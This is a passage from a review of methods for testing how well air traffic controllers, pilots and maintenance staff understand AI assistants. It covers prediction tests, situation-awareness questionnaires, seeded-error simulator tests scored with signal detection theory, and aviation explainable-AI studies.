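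To find out what the explanations contribute, the assessor needs scores without them. Suppose a group of controllers averages 15 out of 24 before studying the explanations and 18 afterwards. Their corrected score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, but some of that gain may come from extra practice. Hase and Bansal's design can't separate the two effects, because their students went over the examples a second time and no comparison group did so without explanations. If another group of controllers improved from 15 to 17 by repeating the exercise without explanations, the explanations would account for only one extra correct answer.

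Marking answers right or wrong stops working when there are many possible outputs. Eight aircraft can land in 40,320 different orders, so almost every prediction of the full order will be wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed measures of how wrong a prediction is. One of them, loss in value, uses the system's own estimates:

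loss in value = value of the output the system chose − value of the output the person predicted

If the assistant is designed to keep total runway time short, the assessor can measure the loss from a wrong prediction as the extra minutes the predicted order would take. For example, if the assistant's order takes 14 minutes, a controller whose prediction differs only in the last two aircraft and would take 14.2 minutes has a loss of 0.2 minutes, while one whose prediction would take 17 minutes has a loss of 3. This measure works only if the assistant can evaluate orders it did not choose.

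Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used this measure in *Loss in Value* to compare two sets of explanations for a program that played an extended form of noughts and crosses. Each of 69 participants predicted 17 moves. Marking the predictions right or wrong showed a difference between the sets on only one move, while loss in value showed noticeable differences on six. One set included a list of the five moves the program had rated highest on its last turn, and many participants praised it. The list helped on three of the six moves but did harm on the other three, because the game had just changed and people still chose from the old list. A controller who relies on the assistant's last proposal could make the same mistake when an aircraft abandons its landing and has to rejoin the queue.

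### What these tests leave out

A controller tested at a desk can spend a minute on a question they would have five seconds to answer at work. The extra time may change which explanation looks best, as well as how well people score. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that explanations faithful to the model and sparse ones, which mention only a few features, were equally good for forward prediction without time pressure, but the sparse ones were better under it. An assessor can limit the time for each question, but the controller still has no radio calls to answer or other aircraft to watch.

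Answers also leak between test-takers. If a provider gives 60 controllers the same 24 cases over a month, those tested later will have heard about the earlier ones' mistakes. New cases solve this for prediction tests, because the correct answers can easily be generated by running the assistant. Factual questions are harder to replace, since the assistant has only so many limits to ask about.

The most serious problem is that every question directs the controller's attention. A controller asked to predict the order when the wind reading is ten minutes old can tell that the reading matters, but nobody points it out on a busy shift. People who predict a system well can still miss its mistakes, as in the apartment-price experiments. Conversely, Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which people could run a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding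 of it was limited or wrong.

A low score is therefore easier to act on than a high one. A controller who predicts the assistant no better than chance whenever it does something unusual needs more training or a better explanation, and the provider can learn this without a simulator. A high score doesn't show whether the controller would notice unusual behaviour at work. The provider could check by giving some controllers both a desk test and a simulator session. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 people are enough to compare measures of understanding with measures of performance. That seems too few, since one or two unusual controllers could create or hide a link between the scores.

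## Testing users in running scenarios

Unlike a desk test, a simulator gives the controller radio calls to answer and other aircraft to watch. The assessor replays realistic traffic with the AI assistant running, and can either interrupt the controller with questions or plant some unsound landing orders without comment and see whether the controller rejects them. Questions can reveal what a controller thinks the assistant is doing, but they also draw attention to whatever they mention. Planted errors avoid this, but a rejection alone doesn't show why the controller objected. Bach and colleagues found that researchers in safety-critical industries mostly use subjective ratings to measure how people work with AI. This may be because both simulator methods take far more work than a questionnaire.

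### Freezing the scenario

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the assessor first works out what the controller needs to know at each stage of the task and writes questions with checkable answers. After the controller has practised with a few interruptions, the test scenario starts. At a random moment, the assessor freezes it and blanks the displays. The controller answers the questions from memory, then the displays return and the traffic continues from where it stopped. Afterwards, the assessor marks the answers against the simulator's record of that moment.

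*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze and leaving three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

Blanking the displays stops the controller from looking up the answers, but it also makes SAGAT partly a memory test. A controller may lose points for not remembering how old the wind reading is, even if they always check its age before accepting a surprising order.

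### Asking while the work continues

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on while users answer questions. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried it alongside SAGAT on 12 air traffic control instructors in a US training simulator. The controller's telephone rang, and the controller picked it up when ready. The experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, started a timer and stopped it when the controller replied. The controller remained responsible for the traffic throughout.

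SPAM measures two delays: the time before the controller picks up the phone, which suggests how busy they are, and the time before they answer the question, which suggests how readily they know the answer or where to find it. The instructors took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer. Most of their answers were right, so how long they took was more informative than how many they got right.

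The questions in that study included which of two named aircraft was lower and whether two aircraft would come into conflict. Testing comprehension of an AI assistant also requires questions about the assistant, because a controller can follow the traffic perfectly without knowing why the assistant proposed an order. The table pairs a question about the traffic with one about the assistant at each of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, and adds a pair about the assistant's limits. Each question has two possible answers, so it would work with either method.

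| | About the traffic | About the assistant's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which is nearer the runway, the jet or the heavy aircraft? | Which did the assistant move last, the jet or the turboprop? |
| Comprehending | Is the gap behind the heavy aircraft long enough for the jet? | Did the assistant put the jet first to avoid a long gap, or because it expects the jet to arrive first? |
| Projecting | Will these two aircraft be too close in three minutes? | If the heavy aircraft flew 20 knots faster, would the assistant still put the jet first? |
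| Knowing the limits | Have pilots reported a change in the wind? | Will the assistant take those reports into account? |

As in a desk test, the assessor can answer the "20 knots faster" question by running a copy of the assistant, but cannot rely on the on-screen explanation to establish why the jet is first.

### How well the questions work

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley counted how often each method detected a difference that researchers had expected, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in about 86 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that followed its procedure properly. SPAM did so in 64 percent. These figures favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it, and critics argue that selecting results by statistical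 significance can make such a method look better than it is.

Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for it, whereas six of 15 SPAM studies did find harm. These results count against the usual objection to SAGAT, that stopping the scenario must disturb the controller. They are plausible because SAGAT stops the traffic, so the controller can't lose track of it while answering. Sarter and Woods also argued that the questions can remind people of things they had not been thinking about.

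A newer experiment suggests that some SPAM questions are more disruptive than others. In *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026), 50 psychology students with no air traffic control experience ran a simulated sector, and most received a call with three questions every two minutes. On average, the students who got no calls had the fewest conflicts between aircraft in the first session, and those asked about the future had the most. Experienced controllers would probably cope better. But questions about what the assistant will do next also concern the future, so an assessor using SPAM should ask few of them or save them for the freezes in a SAGAT session.

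It is less clear whether people who answer well also perform well. Durso and colleagues counted the control actions that each instructor still had to take when the scenario ended. In the SAGAT session, instructors who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left. Those who did better on questions about the present had more left, perhaps because they watched the current traffic instead of planning ahead. A single total score would have hidden this difference. The study had only 12 participants, and none of its questions concerned an AI's reasons, so an applicant who wrote such questions would have to show that the answers predict something useful.

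### Planting unsound decisions

EASA wants end users to notice when something is wrong, and a seeded-error test measures this more directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts such tests with checklists, which may record only that the overseer received training. It warns that the tests need people with experience running experiments, and that the results may not apply in another setting.

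Durso and colleagues also ran seeded-error sessions, for which an expert wrote five errors into each of two 30-minute scenarios, choosing types that had often contributed to real incidents. For example, a pilot read back an instruction wrongly, and a colleague entered the wrong route into the computer. The errors were at least a minute apart, and none came in the first or last two minutes of a scenario. Observers timed how long the instructors took to correct each error.

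These instructors averaged almost 19 years' experience in air traffic control, yet they caught only about half of the errors. Their answers to the SAGAT and SPAM questions did not predict how many they caught when working alone. When they worked with a colleague, SAGAT answers about the present accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the number caught. The link may have been weak partly because the researchers could score only four errors in each scenario, so one lucky catch changed an instructor's score by 25 percentage points. Still, the result gives an assessor little reason to use questions as an easier substitute for seeded errors.

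For the landing-order assistant, the assessor should start from mistakes the assistant has made in testing or in service. Several experienced controllers then judge each candidate order independently, and the assessor keeps only those they agree are unsound. As in a prediction test, some of the sound orders in the test should look odd, so that a controller can't pass by rejecting anything unusual.

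The test works best if the assistant produces the mistake itself, for example because the assessor has fed it an old wind reading. If the assessor edits a good order by hand, the explanation on the screen will still describe the original order, and a controller could spot the mismatch without understanding either. Getting a language model to produce its own mistake is harder. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well people work with an AI assistant. When the researchers instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which would have given the test away. They had to use a program to insert errors into its draft afterwards.

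Once a controller changes one order, the traffic develops differently, and a later order that was unsound in the script may become sound. Assessors can avoid most of this problem by using short scenes that each start from fixed traffic. They also have to set a deadline for each order, after which a rejection doesn't count.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a controller sees 100 landing orders over several sessions, of which 20 are unsound and 80 are sound. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such results, starts from two rates:

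hit rate H = unsound orders rejected ÷ all unsound orders

false-alarm rate F = sound orders rejected ÷ all sound orders

Published figures may use these terms the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice.

The theory assumes that every order arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the controller rejects an order when the suspicion passes a threshold. Unsound orders arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, shows where the controller has put the threshold:

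d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50 percent gives 0, 80 percent gives 0.84 and 10 percent gives −1.28. A controller who can't tell sound orders from unsound ones rejects both equally often and has a d′ of 0. The value of c is positive if the controller is reluctant to reject orders and negative if they reject orders readily.

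| | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound orders rejected | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Sound orders rejected | 8 of 80 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| Response bias, c | 0.22 | −0.42 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 16 of 24 (67%) | 16 of 56 (29%) |

The two controllers caught the same number of errors, so a test that counted only hits would give them the same score. But the second controller caught them largely by rejecting many orders, including half of the sound ones. Peh and colleagues point out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. At work, the second controller would lose much of the assistant's benefit and send the analysts mostly false reports.

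The second controller has a low d′ and so needs training in how to tell good orders from bad. A controller with a d′ of 2.12 who still let most errors through would have a high c, and might only need encouragement to act on their doubts.

The formulas fail if a controller catches all 20 errors, because z(1) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds a half to the number rejected and one to the total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 ÷ 21, or 98 percent. The correction is rough with so few unsound orders. For example, a controller who rejected all 100 orders would get a d′ of about −0.5, when it should be 0.

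### Why the controller rejected the order

A high d′ shows that a controller can tell sound orders from unsound ones, but not how. The instructors in Durso's study caught half of the errors through their own expertise, with no AI involved. A controller may likewise reject an order because it puts a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one, which any controller would notice. Rejecting it makes the runway safer but is no evidence that the controller understands the assistant.

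The assessor therefore has to ask for the reason. Suppose three controllers reject an arrival order that the assistant based on an old wind reading. The first explains that the wind reading is old, so the arrival times must be wrong for every aircraft from the west. The second says that the heavy aircraft is clearly going to arrive first. The third always puts heavy aircraft first. All three are right to reject the order, but only the first could tell an engineer what to fix, and the third will also reject the next correct order that puts a lighter aircraft ahead of a heavy one.

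Asking straight after a rejection would warn the controller that the order mattered, so it is better to replay the scene at the end. Peh and colleagues also wait until candidates have submitted their work, then switch the AI off and ask about it. They give credit for a correct description of the work even if the work is wrong, which separates making a mistake from not understanding one's own work. An assessor could also ask about orders the controller accepted, including some sound ones so that being asked about an order doesn't suggest it was wrong.

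People can invent good reasons for their decisions afterwards, especially while watching a replay. To check understanding without relying on their explanations, the assessor could plant two kinds of error in the scenario. A controller could catch the first kind from the radar picture alone, but the second only by knowing something about the assistant, such as that it receives no radio calls. If controllers catch 90 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second, their skill in the job accounts for most of the errors they catch. The assessor could also give the same scenes to equally experienced controllers not trained on the assistant. If the untrained controllers catch 13 of 20 errors and the trained controllers catch 16, the training accounts for at most about three.

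### Errors that are too common

One order in five is unsound in this test, compared with one in a hundred in the earlier invented example. People who often encounter errors have good reason to look for them, so the test probably makes controllers seem better at catching errors than they are at work.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much better. In the formula that Peh and colleagues use, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what is at stake:

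best threshold = (share sound ÷ share unsound) × (stakes if the order is sound ÷ stakes if it is unsound)

The threshold is how many times more likely the signs the controller sees must be with an unsound order than with a sound one to justify rejection. It is proportional to the ratio of sound to unsound orders, which is 4 (80 ÷ 20) in the test and 99 (99 ÷ 1) in service. The best threshold in service is therefore about 25 times as high as in the test.

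Suppose the first controller had chosen the best threshold for the test and would choose the best one for work, with the same stakes and the same d′ of 2.12. The hit rate would fall from 80 percent to about 25 percent, and the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. The controller would understand the assistant as well as before but would reasonably trust it more often when in doubt.

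Nobody sets a threshold this precisely, so the real fall could be smaller. It could also be larger, because people who rarely find errors may stop looking, which would lower d′ too. Either way, a manager should not use the 80 percent to estimate how many faults controllers will report. The d′ is safer to carry over from the test, although it was measured while controllers were paying attention.

Testing at a realistic error rate would take a lot of simulator time. If one order in a hundred is wrong, each controller has to handle 2,000 orders to encounter twenty errors, which takes 50 hours at 40 orders an hour. A provider could instead test a small group at a lower error rate than the other controllers face, such as one in fifty, and see how far the group's hit rate falls below theirs.

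### Crews who expect trouble

Controllers and pilots know that simulator sessions usually include an emergency, so they may check each order more carefully than they would in normal work, even if the assessor has planted no problems. Telling them to work as usual, as Durso and colleagues did, probably helps only a little.

The assessor can measure this effect by including sessions with no seeded errors. Suppose the logs show that controllers change 5 percent of the assistant's orders at work but 15 percent in an error-free session with similar traffic. They are evidently more suspicious in the simulator, so the share of seeded errors they catch there will overstate the share they would catch at work. Hiding the test in training for something else, such as a closed runway, also helps because the controllers' attention is elsewhere when the bad order appears. Controllers need to know in general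 that their training may include such errors, or they may stop trusting the trainers.

Seeded errors should also come before any questions about the assistant. A controller who has just been asked whether the assistant takes pilots' wind reports into account will watch the wind more closely afterwards. Durso and colleagues ran their seeded-error sessions first for all the instructors and asked the SAGAT and SPAM questions in later scenarios.

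### Eye tracking and physiological measures

Eye tracking can help explain why a user failed to catch a problem. If a controller accepted an order based on old wind data, the recording shows whether they looked at the age of the reading. If they did look, it can't show whether they failed to see what the age meant or understood it and let the order stand, so the assessor still has to ask.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* concludes that eye tracking measures only the perception level of situation awareness. Four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with answers given under SAGAT or a similar method found a significant link. The equipment is also sensitive to changes in light and uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

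Heart rate and brain activity are even less direct measures of comprehension, because they also change with workload and stress. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 21 expert and student controllers working with an AI system that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. The controllers' mental workload was lower when the system explained its proposals with heat maps. They may have understood the proposals more quickly, or the heat maps may have reassured them enough that they checked less. The researchers did not test comprehension, so the recordings cannot distinguish between these explanations. Seeded errors could help, since d′ should fall if the controllers checked less but not if they understood more quickly.

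## What aviation experiments have measured

Researchers have shown AI explanations to pilots and controllers in several simulator studies. Some studies recorded how people acted on the AI's advice, but most asked for opinions or ratings, which are weak evidence of comprehension. In one study of AI agents for air traffic control, researchers let controllers watch an agent work and listened to what they said about it, without using ratings or test questions.

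### Diagnosing an agent by watching it

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation service provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project is developing software agents that propose clearances, such as instructions to change height or heading. Controllers watched two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector.

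Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. Falcon plans further ahead. It works out the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the other aircraft that path would affect and the aircraft those would affect in turn, then optimises all their plans together. Falcon's display showed these plans as lines. Controllers had to infer what Hawk might do next from a list of its recent clearances.

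For both agents, the display also marked the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit what the agent can safely do with the aircraft the controller has selected. Under Hawk's rule, an aircraft is relevant if it risks coming too close to the selected one. Aircraft in the simulation had to stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart.

The researchers asked the controllers to think aloud, especially about how well the displays helped them understand the agents. This method records people's reasoning as it happens instead of relying on their memory of it, and it can reveal misunderstandings the test designers hadn't thought to ask about.

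In one exercise, Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was gaining at 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so two aircraft ten miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile separation minimum. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another.

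Because the display marked TomJet, the controllers could name the aircraft, the kind of situation and the mistake in judging it. If it had shown only the clearances, they would have had to guess which aircraft Hawk was treating as a problem. Those details would be far more useful to an engineer than a report of "bad sequence, ignored".

The display did not always help this much. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft called AKK8 when the controllers thought it could have gone back to navigating for itself, and they said they did not understand why. They found Falcon harder to follow than Hawk, although Falcon showed more. One comment was that its display was "a lot to interpret".

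The study comes close to testing comprehension, but the researchers report what the controllers concluded without checking it against Hawk's rules. The TomJet diagnosis is plausible and would be easy to check, because if the controllers were right, they should be able to predict that Hawk will mark other slow catch-ups as relevant too. The researchers don't report how often the controllers' diagnoses were wrong or how many controllers took part. The controllers also had no traffic to handle, and the researchers had asked them to look for reasons, so on a busy shift they might not have wondered about TomJet at all.

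Seeing how the agents worked sometimes made the controllers trust them less. One described a "negativity" that grew each time an agent failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. This loss of trust may be healthy, since the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that could supply the missing answers. It lets controllers and instructors replay each conflict step by step and see which strategy the agent picked from a ranked list and how its plan changed as a result. The designers consider this too much detail for routine operations and intend it for training and validation. An assessor could mark a controller's diagnosis against the replay.

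### Pilots and a limit they had been told about

Researchers at LMU Munich and the Bavarian institute fortiss began their work on pilots by interviewing four experienced ones, three of them test pilots and one who had flown for an airline. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports that the pilots worried most about software that could not cope when a flight became complicated. They also wanted reasons for its advice, especially when the advice differed from what they expected.

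However, advice can match a pilot's expectations and still be wrong. A later experiment by some of the same researchers included such a case. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to choose diversion airports in a flight simulator. A tablet listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, and the time and fuel needed to reach them. The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that a pilot would struggle to see why one airport ranked first.

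The pilots worked in four groups of eight. The first group had only the table, which appeared once the emergency had begun. The second also got up to three recommended airports. The third got no recommendations but had the table throughout the flight, with coloured hints about possible problems such as a wet runway. The fourth had the hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

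In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the system did not account for traffic, and Hanover was filling up because other flights to Hamburg also had to divert. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
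|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain. The pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to make the mistake, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.92 to 39.

Before the flights, the researchers told the pilots that the system considered only what the table showed, and encouraged them to think further for themselves. Any pilot who remembered this could have answered a question at a desk about whether the system took traffic into account, but most of the pilots given recommendations didn't apply it during the flights. The two in that group who did think of the traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. This fits the apartment-price experiments,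 where the harm from seeing the model's workings did not appear when people had made their own estimate first.

The result suggests that telling professionals about a limit may not be enough to make them allow for it. The pilots who chose Hanover may not have understood the limit, but they might instead have forgotten it, or remembered it without thinking of the other flights. The airline's preferences may also have influenced the choice, because any pilot who asked learned that the company preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. Asking the pilots afterwards what the system considered would have helped to separate these explanations.

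In interviews after the flights, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system's figures included, for example whether the remaining fuel counted the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had recommended a certain airport. For a tool like this, an assessor should probably start by asking pilots what goes into each number.

A display sometimes influenced people even when they understood it. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Many pilots considered these runways perfectly usable but found the red hard to ignore, and one said they looked at Hanover because of it.

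In the second scenario, nearly every pilot would have failed if an assessor had marked them against the opinions of four other pilots. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The four pilots had discussed this case beforehand and said they would fly to Faro or go back to Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support.

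### Feeling that one understands

In the early 2020s, the European research projects ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS showed air traffic staff AI outputs with explanations. The projects' algorithms are now old, but people's reactions to the explanations are still worth studying. ARTIMATION and MAHALO both asked controllers to rate their own understanding.

*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes ARTIMATION's main experiment. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting, changing and combining them, searched for ways to keep aircraft apart. Twenty-one people took part at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Ten were students about to start at a control centre. The other 11, described as "experts", were seven instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training.

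Participants watched a 45-second video of a developing conflict, then studied the algorithm's solution for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use themselves and filled in questionnaires. The "black box" version showed only the proposed paths and instructions. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last safe moment to act.

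On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated how well they understood the way the solution had come about:

| | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

People thus felt they understood the algorithm best when they saw the least explanation of it. When the researchers combined this rating with one for how easy the solution was to understand, the black box scored significantly higher than the storyboard. The extra material may have confused people, but a single clear solution is also easy to read, which may have made people feel they knew how the algorithm had reached it. Ratings can't distinguish between these two possibilities. As the participants were already drawing solutions, the researchers could have asked them to draw what the algorithm would propose if one aircraft were flying faster, and marked the drawings.

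Cartocci and colleagues, whose brain recordings showed lower workload with heat maps, seem to have analysed the same 21 people. They asked whether the solutions were comprehensible but published no result for that question. They found that willingness to use the tool was higher with the heat map. Their measure of willingness combined whether people would like to use the tool in future with whether they liked the interface. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two questions under the name "acceptability" and found that the black box scored higher.

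The two papers would have led a developer to opposite designs. They describe the number of sessions differently, which may partly explain the conflict. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the MAHALO simulations, which had a larger group of working controllers. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers kept the data from 32. The simulations tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions, and whether explanations help.

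Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that gave advice in one of three styles. The advice matched the controller's own solutions, matched the group's, or came from a model optimised without regard to either. It was displayed as a line showing the new heading, as that line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or as the line and diagram with a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations of style and display twice, and the simulation paused each time for ratings. Among other things, controllers rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed with the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution."

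The main effects that Westin and colleagues highlight come from the style of the advice, which affected whether controllers accepted it, how far they agreed with it and how similar they found it to their own solution. Controllers responded more positively to the optimised advice if they liked to leave about as much distance between aircraft as it did. An earlier project, MUFASA, secretly replayed 16 controllers' own past solutions to them as automated advice. The controllers accepted these more often and faster than other solutions. So acceptance partly measures whether the advice looks familiar, and a controller can recognise a familiar solution without knowing how the system reached it.

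*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* uses a grid to explain the thinking behind MAHALO. "Confusing AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller doesn't understand, while "Peculiar AI" does something strange but the controller understands why. The grid leaves out strange advice that is wrong, although controllers need explanations partly to tell clever advice from a mistake. MAHALO varied how familiar and how well explained the advice was but did not set out to vary whether it was sound, so it could not show whether the explanations helped controllers tell good advice from bad.

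ARTIMATION led to TRUSTY, which applies similar ideas to remote digital towers, where controllers manage an airport from another location. Brian Hilburn, who worked on MAHALO, took part in a 2025 study with Fennedy and others. According to Cartocci and colleagues, the study found that controllers valued explanations most when they had to document a decision or when the AI disagreed with them, and often didn't need one when it agreed. The Munich pilots had said much the same in 2021. The Hanover case shows why this is risky, since a pilot who was already thinking of Hanover would have had no reason to ask why the system recommended it.

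### Trust without explanations

TAPAS tested two prototypes with staff of ENAIRE, the Spanish air navigation service provider. Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day exercise for each prototype in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

The first prototype worked on plans for the next day. When a sector was due to receive more flights than it could handle, the system chose which ones to delay on the ground. It had learned to do this by trial and reward. A separate decision tree, trained to imitate its choices, supplied the explanations. The tree can therefore give a reason that played no part in the original choice, which is the risk that EASA's validity objective addresses.

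The staff found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They thought the system showed more detail than they would consult at work, though it might be useful in certification and training. They saw little need for explanations even at a higher level of automation. They already use CASA, a program that allocates delays automatically, and they trust it because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them.

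The second prototype helped controllers to keep aircraft apart. Its display showed which aircraft the system predicted would come too close, when, and how badly. It also ranked the possible clearances by how likely they were to solve the problem. The designers included no explanations of the algorithm. The display resembles the one of relevant aircraft in Project Bluebird, and it suits a controller who has little time to read.

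For the first exercise, the researchers watched over people's shoulders, held debriefings, and used questionnaires on workload, automation and situation awareness. CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, a summary from the EU's research information service, quotes the project coordinator as reporting "impressive user acceptance". TAPAS's *Explainability and Trust* concludes that trust matters more to operators than explanations do, but that explanations help build trust beforehand, mainly during certification and training.

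People work well with CASA even though they can't see how it reaches its results, which is a fair challenge to EASA's question. But CASA's users have time to notice a poor result, while an approach controller may have only seconds, and CASA's mistakes mostly just add minutes of delay. TAPAS is still likely to have some influence. CORDIS reports that EASA was interested in using the project's results on higher automation in its AI guidance, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that funded the project, announced plans to adapt the algorithms further to keep en-route aircraft apart.

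### What people on the ground ask for

People who build and repair aircraft also use AI. In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) gave 15 managers at an aerospace company a set of cards, each naming a feature of an imagined planning and scheduling system. The managers sorted the cards by whether the feature would help explainability, hinder it or make no difference, then ranked the cards within each group.

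Twelve of the 15 managers thought that help sections, useful error messages and consistent results would make the system more explainable. Most thought that technical jargon would make it less explainable. The researchers report transparency of algorithms as the highest priority, with a median rank of 2 among the helpful features. But eight managers had put the card for that feature in the neutral group, so its median rank comes from at most seven people.

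These are opinions about a system that nobody in the study had used, and a feature people ask for may not help them understand. One manager said similarly that charts make a result easier to read without changing whether one understands the reason for it. The study is useful for choosing which explanations to try first, but its participants were managers in manufacturing, so it is weak evidence of what a pilot or controller would want.

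*Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 102 complete responses, collected between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third of the respondents were technicians and another third were maintenance managers. Only 37 percent trusted AI to help with maintenance tasks, and 42 percent were neutral. In the same survey, 72 percent were confident in AI's ability to make accurate and timely decisions, but most of them chose "somewhat" confident.

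Fifty-five percent of respondents said it was extremely important to understand how AI systems make decisions, and another 40 percent called it very or somewhat important. The survey did not test whether they understood any system they used. Testing this should be easier in maintenance than in a cockpit. An assessor could show a technician an engine warning and ask which sensor readings led to it and what else could have caused those readings. The assessor could then compare the answers with the system's records and the workshop's findings.

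### How much of this is about comprehension

| Study | Participants | Evidence on understanding | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter and colleagues, Hawk and Falcon | Controllers | Comments made aloud, not scored | Remarks about trust |
| Zhang and colleagues, diversions | 32 airline pilots | Whether they considered something the system ignored | Choices, decision times, opinions |
| Hurter and colleagues, ARTIMATION | 11 experts, 10 students | Self-ratings | Agreement, trust, acceptability, brain activity |
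| Cartocci and colleagues | Apparently the same 21 people | Self-rating, no result published | Workload, willingness to use |
| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO | 32 controllers | One self-rating | Acceptance, agreement, workload, response time |
| Valle and colleagues, TAPAS | ENAIRE staff | Observation and debriefings | Questionnaires on workload and situation awareness |
| Morandini and colleagues | 15 manufacturing managers | Opinions on what would help | Ranking of features |
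| Miller and colleagues | 102 people in maintenance | Ratings of how important it is | Trust, confidence |

None of the results in the third column is a score on questions with known answers. The simulator study by Sarter and Woods still comes closest, but it concerned older automation. For AI, the most direct evidence is from the diversion experiment, which tested each pilot on only one gap in the system's knowledge.

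Evidence is scarce more because of what researchers asked than because of whom they could recruit. MAHALO had 32 working controllers and paused the simulation 18 times for each. If the researchers had used one question per pause to ask what the agent would advise after a small change in the traffic, they would have collected 576 answers they could mark.

Small samples are a problem for only some conclusions. Six of eight pilots overlooked the traffic at Hanover, which is enough to show that professionals can miss a limit they have heard about. It is a poor guide to how often this would happen in an airline, where two pilots would discuss the choice. Comparisons between displays are even less reliable, as the conflicting results from ARTIMATION show.

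Applying results from students to licensed staff seems risky. ARTIMATION's students rated their own understanding higher than the experts rated theirs, and trusted the solutions more. When the AI's solution differed from their own, mostly students began to doubt theirs, while experts tended to treat theirs as the benchmark. A test on students could therefore exaggerate how readily controllers would follow bad advice. The heat map lowered measured workload by a similar amount in both groups, so some effects may carry over, but with only 10 and 11 people in the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

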